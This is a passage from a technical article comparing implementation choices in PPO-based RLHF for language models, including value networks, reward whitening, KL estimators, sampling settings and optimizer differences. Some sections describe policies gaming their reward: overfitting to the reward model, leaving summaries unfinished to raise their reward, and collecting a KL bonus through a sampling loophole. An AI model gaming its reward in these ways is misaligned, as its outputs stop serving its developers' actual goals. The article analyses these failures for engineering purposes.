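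Havrilla and colleagues put more weight on batch size, recommending at least 128 texts per iteration to reduce the variation between runs. In their dialogue experiments, policies overfitted heavily to the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak, so the team stopped runs early. Larger batches also helped limit this because the policy made fewer updates in one pass through the prompts. The paper gives no measurements for smaller batches, such as the roughly 27 texts per update that RL4LMs used or TRL's default mini-batch of one text.

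### One network or two

PPO trains the policy and the value function toward different goals. When they share a network, each update follows the gradient of a combined loss:

loss = policy loss + c × value loss

TRL's example sets c to 0.1, so errors in predicting the reward change the same weights that determine the policy's choice of words. These errors are largest at the start of training.

According to Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's 2019 code initialized the weights of the value function's output layer to zero. The gradient that passes through this layer into the shared network is proportional to those weights, so on the first update the value loss changes only the output layer. This partly protects the shared network, but the protection fades as the output layer's weights move away from zero.

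In 2020, OpenAI compared the two designs on Reddit summaries, and the policy with a separate value network earned clearly more reward. Their explanation was that updates to a shared value function can partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They measured the reward model's score and did not ask labelers to compare the two policies' summaries. The separate network also takes up memory, so trlX's developers still had a reason to share layers after OpenAI published this result.

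A separate value function can start as a copy of the reward model, as OpenAI's did. The Pythia reproduction kept this setting, which reportedly improved the first gradients to the policy. Any benefit probably comes from the copied network's internal features, which already help to tell good summaries from bad ones. It can't come from accurate first predictions. For one summary with a reward of 0.65, the copied value function would begin by predicting about −5. Its predictions would also jump by up to 2 points from one token to the next, and PPO would treat each jump as evidence about that token.

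RL4LMs had separate policy and value networks from its first release, and TRL adopted them when Hugging Face rewrote its PPO trainer. In Santacroce and colleagues' test on Llama 7B, separate weights won more comparisons than shared ones, which agrees with OpenAI's result. Sharing worked well enough for a small model with an easy reward, as in TRL's film-review example, but both tests are evidence against making it the default for larger models.

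### Scaling rewards and advantages

Whitening a set of numbers means subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the advantages in every batch, so the size of the policy's updates did not depend on the scale of the reward. It also whitened the per-token rewards, after subtracting the KL penalty, but then added the mean back:

r′ = (r − m) / s + m

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards at all tokens in the batch.

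A blog post, *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO* (2023), argues that this second step is unnecessary. The formula multiplies every reward by 1/s and adds a constant, b = m(1 − 1/s). The value function can learn to predict the rescaled rewards, including the constant, so the advantages become 1/s times the original ones. Whitening the advantages then removes the factor 1/s.

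This argument works when all texts have the same length, as in OpenAI's style tasks. It is weaker when the policy decides when to stop, because b is added at every token and so adds up to more in a longer text. The post suggests that the value function could learn to predict how many tokens remain, but that corrects only for the expected number. If b is negative, a text that stops earlier than predicted receives fewer of these penalties and so has a higher advantage.

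The effect can be large. If every summary in a batch has 48 tokens, a score of 3 and no KL penalty, then m is 0.0625, s is about 0.43, and b is about −0.083. Ten extra tokens would lower a summary's whitened reward by 0.83, as much as lowering its original score by 0.36.

The Pythia reproduction found that policies trained with reward whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons than those trained without it, but the two did about equally well among summaries of similar length. This supports the post's practical conclusion that reward whitening can be dropped, though dropping it does change summary length. Hugging Face turned reward whitening off by default in TRL's rewritten trainer.

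trlX scales something else. It divides the reward model's score for the whole text by a running standard deviation s and leaves the KL penalty as it is, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by s. The same post makes this point about reward normalization in general. In the Pythia reproduction, the scores from 6.9-billion-parameter reward models had a standard deviation of about 1.9. If trlX's scores varied as much, its β of 0.005 or 0.01 would correspond to about 0.01 or 0.02 on the original scale, well below OpenAI's 0.05.

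The effective penalty also changes during a run. If the policy learns to produce texts with similar scores, s falls and the penalty weakens, when the reward model may already be overrating the output. Part of the gain Havrilla and colleagues report from scaling could have come from a more suitable effective β.

In more recent results, scaling rewards across a whole batch has worked better. Hugging Face's documentation for TRL describes a recipe that keeps PPO's loss but has no value function. It divides rewards by their standard deviation over the batch and averages the loss over all tokens, so a long answer counts for more than a short one. This combination outperformed GRPO and DAPO, a later method based on GRPO.

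One possible reason is that GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation among answers to a single prompt. If three answers score 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, their advantages become −1, 0 and 1, which exaggerates tiny differences. Using a standard deviation over many prompts, as trlX also did, avoids this. But the recipe also changes how the loss is averaged, so its success can't be credited to the scaling alone.

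### When the KL penalty becomes a bonus

PPO has to compute each token's log-probability under the distribution that produced the token. OpenAI's 2019 code did this by dividing the logits by the temperature both when sampling and when computing log-probabilities. In an informal test, Huang and colleagues left out the second division, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected while performance fell. TRL's example avoids the problem by sampling at a temperature of 1.

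Other sampling settings can create a mismatch that the policy exploits. Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, the word "fine" and the end-of-text marker.

| Next token | Reference model ρ | Policy π | log(π/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.59 |
| End-of-text marker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.61 |

The log-ratio is −0.59 for "fine" and 1.61 for the end-of-text marker, so the true KL divergence is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = 0.51 nats. If the sampler follows the policy, it produces each token half the time, and the log-ratios average 0.51. But if a minimum length blocks the end-of-text marker, the sampler produces "fine" every time, and every log-ratio is −0.59. The penalty is then negative, so subtracting it at β = 0.2 adds 0.12 to the reward at each token, or 5.6 over 48 tokens. By comparison, TRL's classifier gives a clearly positive sentence only about 2.5. The policy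 can get this bonus without changing its output, because the sampler could only produce "fine".

Top-k sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens, has a similar weakness. The policy can move probability onto tokens that the sampler will never pick, which makes the sampled tokens less probable than under the reference model. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* warns about both settings and notes that exploiting this loophole may be easier for a policy than earning the intended reward. It recommends sampling from all tokens with no minimum length, as the film-review notebook does, and keeping the divergence between 0 and 10 nats.

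RL4LMs' IMDB settings included a minimum length of 48 tokens and top-k sampling with k = 50. At its starting β of 0.1, the shift in the example would add a bonus of 2.8 over a whole text, while the sentiment score can't exceed 1. The results show no sign that the policies exploited this loophole on a large scale, since their text stayed almost as fluent as untuned GPT-2's. With only 50 updates at a low learning rate, they had little time to find it. The adaptive controller would also have reduced the bonus, because it lowers β when the estimated divergence is below the target. With the gain given in the paper, β can fall by up to 4 percent per update, so 50 updates could have lowered it from 0.1 to 0.013.

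A different estimate of the divergence can prevent the negative values. An older TRL configuration from Hugging Face offers four versions of the penalty and uses the plain log-ratio by default. The next table applies all four to the two-token example and adds the estimate that GRPO normally uses.

| Penalty at each token | Average with unrestricted sampling | With the end marker blocked |
|---|---|---|
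| Log-ratio, log(π/ρ) | 0.51 | −0.59 |
| Absolute value of the log-ratio | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Half the squared log-ratio | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Exact divergence, summed over the vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| GRPO's estimate, ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π) | 0.51 | 0.21 |

Only the exact sum gives the true divergence in both columns. It requires each model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which for GPT-2 is about 50,000 per model at each position, while the log-ratio requires one per model. The absolute value and the square stay positive but overstate the divergence in this example even when the sampling is correct.

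An estimate can have the right average and still push the policy in an unintended direction, depending on where it enters the calculation. OpenAI and all three libraries subtract the log-ratio from the reward. The policy gradient then multiplies it by the gradient of the text's log-probability, which on average gives the gradient of the intended divergence:

∇ KL(π‖ρ) = E_π[ log(π/ρ) ∇ log π ]

GRPO instead adds its estimate to the loss and differentiates it directly. For texts sampled from the current policy, the average result is

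E_π[ ∇( ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π) ) ] = −E_ρ[ ∇ log π ] = ∇ KL(ρ‖π)

This is the gradient of a different divergence because the two models are swapped. KL(ρ‖π) grows quickly when the policy stops producing text that the reference model would write, while KL(π‖ρ) grows quickly when the policy produces text that the reference model almost never would. With a learned reward, the second is usually the greater concern because the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text. The early libraries' plain log-ratio is therefore a sound choice as long as sampling is unrestricted.

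### A fixed or adaptive coefficient

TRL and RL4LMs made the adaptive KL controller part of their standard PPO setup, although OpenAI had used it only for its style tasks. *Lecture 10* of the online textbook RLHF Book traces the idea to a 2017 version of PPO that doubled or halved the KL coefficient β when the divergence missed its target.

Practitioners have since returned to a small, fixed β, according to the RLHF Book, and many recipes for training models to reason have no KL term. TRL's developers deleted their controller after version 0.11.4. Hugging Face lists a β of 0.001 among the GRPO settings for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the recipe with batch-level scaling, β is 0, which also removes any harm from its mildly restricted sampling.

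These low values are less suitable for summaries. The case for removing the penalty comes from tasks with a different kind of reward. A program that checks a mathematical answer is hard to exploit, while a reward model trained on human choices has errors that a policy can exploit. Havrilla and colleagues write that the coefficient can be relaxed for dialogue but matters for summaries. In the Pythia reproduction, two 1-billion-parameter policies collapsed even with OpenAI's β of 0.05. Later practice agrees with OpenAI's choice of a fixed coefficient for summaries, but this reflects what developers now prefer, and the sources give no controlled comparison of fixed and adaptive coefficients.

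### Cutting a text at its end

In OpenAI's 2019 style tasks, a continuation without a period between tokens 16 and 24 received a reward of −1, regardless of the reward model's score. The code sampled all 24 tokens even if an end-of-text marker came earlier, but the reward model scored only the text up to the period. OpenAI used the same rule for summaries, but with a line break between tokens 55 and 75 instead of a period.

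A fixed reward of −1 for leaving out the period penalizes only texts that would otherwise score higher. The 2019 reward model's scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's texts. If the scores were normally distributed, about one text in six would score below −1 and would get a higher reward by leaving out the period.

The problem is greater when the reward variance has not been set to 1. The Pythia reproduction gives a reward of −1 to any summary without an end-of-text marker, but it includes two summaries from its smallest SFT model that a larger reward model scores at −3.4 and −4.0. With that reward model, both would have received a higher reward if they had lacked the marker. Once the policy's summaries regularly score above −1, the reward favors ending them, and the trained policies did learn to stop.

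Hugging Face recommends that TRL's rewritten trainer subtract a fixed penalty from the score of an unfinished text, so leaving a poor text unfinished can't raise its score. But the reward model was trained only on finished texts, so its scores for unfinished ones may mean little. Replacing the score with a set value avoids relying on those scores, and a value well below the normal range would also remove any benefit from leaving a poor text unfinished.

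The early libraries left out such rules. TRL's notebook draws a random length for each continuation, so the classifier often scores an incomplete sentence, and RL4LMs' film reviews all stop at 48 tokens. Neither task required the policy to finish its text. Summarization does, but the reward model in CarperAI's GPT-J run scored each summary at its last word, so the policy was not rewarded for producing the end-of-text marker.

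### TensorFlow's Adam and PyTorch's

Adam, the optimizer in all these projects, adjusts the step for each weight to the size of that weight's recent gradients. It keeps a running average m̂ of the gradient and v̂ of its square, both corrected for having started at zero. A small constant ε, epsilon, prevents division by zero. OpenAI wrote its 2019 code in TensorFlow, while TRL, RL4LMs and trlX all use PyTorch, and the two frameworks apply epsilon differently. For the usual averaging rate of 0.999, the steps at update t are

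PyTorch: learning rate × m̂ / ( √v̂ + ε )

TensorFlow: learning rate × m̂ / ( √v̂ + ε / √(1 − 0.999^t) )

When epsilon is set to the same value in both libraries, TensorFlow's is in effect 32 times as large as PyTorch's on the first update, 3 times as large on the 100th and 1.3 times as large on the 1,000th. The difference matters most for weights with small gradients. If epsilon is set to 10⁻⁵ and a weight's first gradient is 10⁻⁶, PyTorch moves the weight by 9 percent of the learning rate and TensorFlow by 0.3 percent.

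Huang and colleagues measured the effect by recording the prompts, continuations and rewards from OpenAI's code and training on that data with each optimizer. The table shows the results after the first two epochs. The ratio q is a token's new probability divided by its old one.

| | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch with TensorFlow's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence between new and old policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
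| Tokens affected by clipping | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest q | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest q | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch's Adam moved the policy about six times as far by the first measure, and copying TensorFlow's formula removed nearly all the difference. Despite the larger steps, the smallest GPT-2 performed roughly the same with either optimizer. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in divergence, including one of 17.5 nats in a sentiment run, almost three times the target of 6.

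This finding therefore matters more for trlX's large models than for TRL's and RL4LMs' film-review runs. TRL's notebook doesn't set epsilon. If the trainer used PyTorch's default of 10⁻⁸, the first step in the earlier example would have been 99 percent of the learning rate.

But copying TensorFlow's formula isn't essential. The Pythia reproduction used a PyTorch version of Adam with an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ and trained successful policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Its learning rate was lower than OpenAI's, which may have kept the early steps small enough for training to work.

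The frameworks also compute the variance for whitening differently, but this hardly matters. TensorFlow divides by the number of values, n, while PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default. The resulting standard deviations differ by 6 percent for nine values, but by only 0.002 percent for the 24,576 tokens in one of OpenAI's style batches.

Huang and colleagues paid close attention to such details but still did not get a working summarizer from the 2019 method. Their trial run took almost four days and cost about $3,000, on a machine priced at $31.21 an hour. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and did not learn to copy well-chosen sentences as OpenAI's had. They decided not to pursue the summarization tasks, so the learning curves that match OpenAI's cover only the style tasks.

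### PPO and REINFORCE

RL4LMs also kept OpenAI's choice of PPO. In a footnote, Ramamurthy and colleagues say they left REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm from 1992, out of their benchmark because earlier work had shown PPO to be "strictly superior to REINFORCE in multiple domains". They cite the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, whose experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Policies in such experiments usually start out acting randomly, unlike a pretrained language model, which already writes fluent text.

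REINFORCE raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to its advantage. On PPO's first pass over a batch, the gradient is the same:

∇( q(t) A(t) ) = A(t) ∇ log π(t), when q(t) = 1

PPO differs from REINFORCE with a learned value function only when it makes further updates on the same texts. Clipping then limits how far the token probabilities can usefully move. In the early updates that Huang and colleagues recorded from OpenAI's code, fewer than one token in 200 reached that limit, so at that stage PPO was behaving almost like this form of REINFORCE with several passes over the data.

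Current methods often loosen the clipping limit. Hugging Face lists a clip range of 10 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.2 in the early libraries. A token with a positive advantage can therefore become 11 times as probable before clipping stops the increase, up from 1.2 times. Clipping never limits the decrease for a token with a negative advantage, because the lower bound, 1 − 10, is below zero and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. DeepSeek also splits each set of 8,192 sampled answers into 16 mini-batches, so the policy changes several times before training has used all the answers. Training a strong model evidently doesn't require tight clipping, at least when a program can check the answers.

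The learned value function also turned out to be optional. RLOO, a form of REINFORCE, doesn't use one and outperformed PPO, according to the RLOO paper. Hugging Face describes a recipe with batch-level scaling that has no value function either. These results contradict the claim that PPO is strictly superior, though they don't show that REINFORCE is better on every task.

RL4LMs' developers could have run a closer test of whether PPO's repeated, clipped updates helped on the film reviews. Their library already included A2C, which combines a REINFORCE-style update with a learned value function, and they could have run it on those reviews with the same five seeds.
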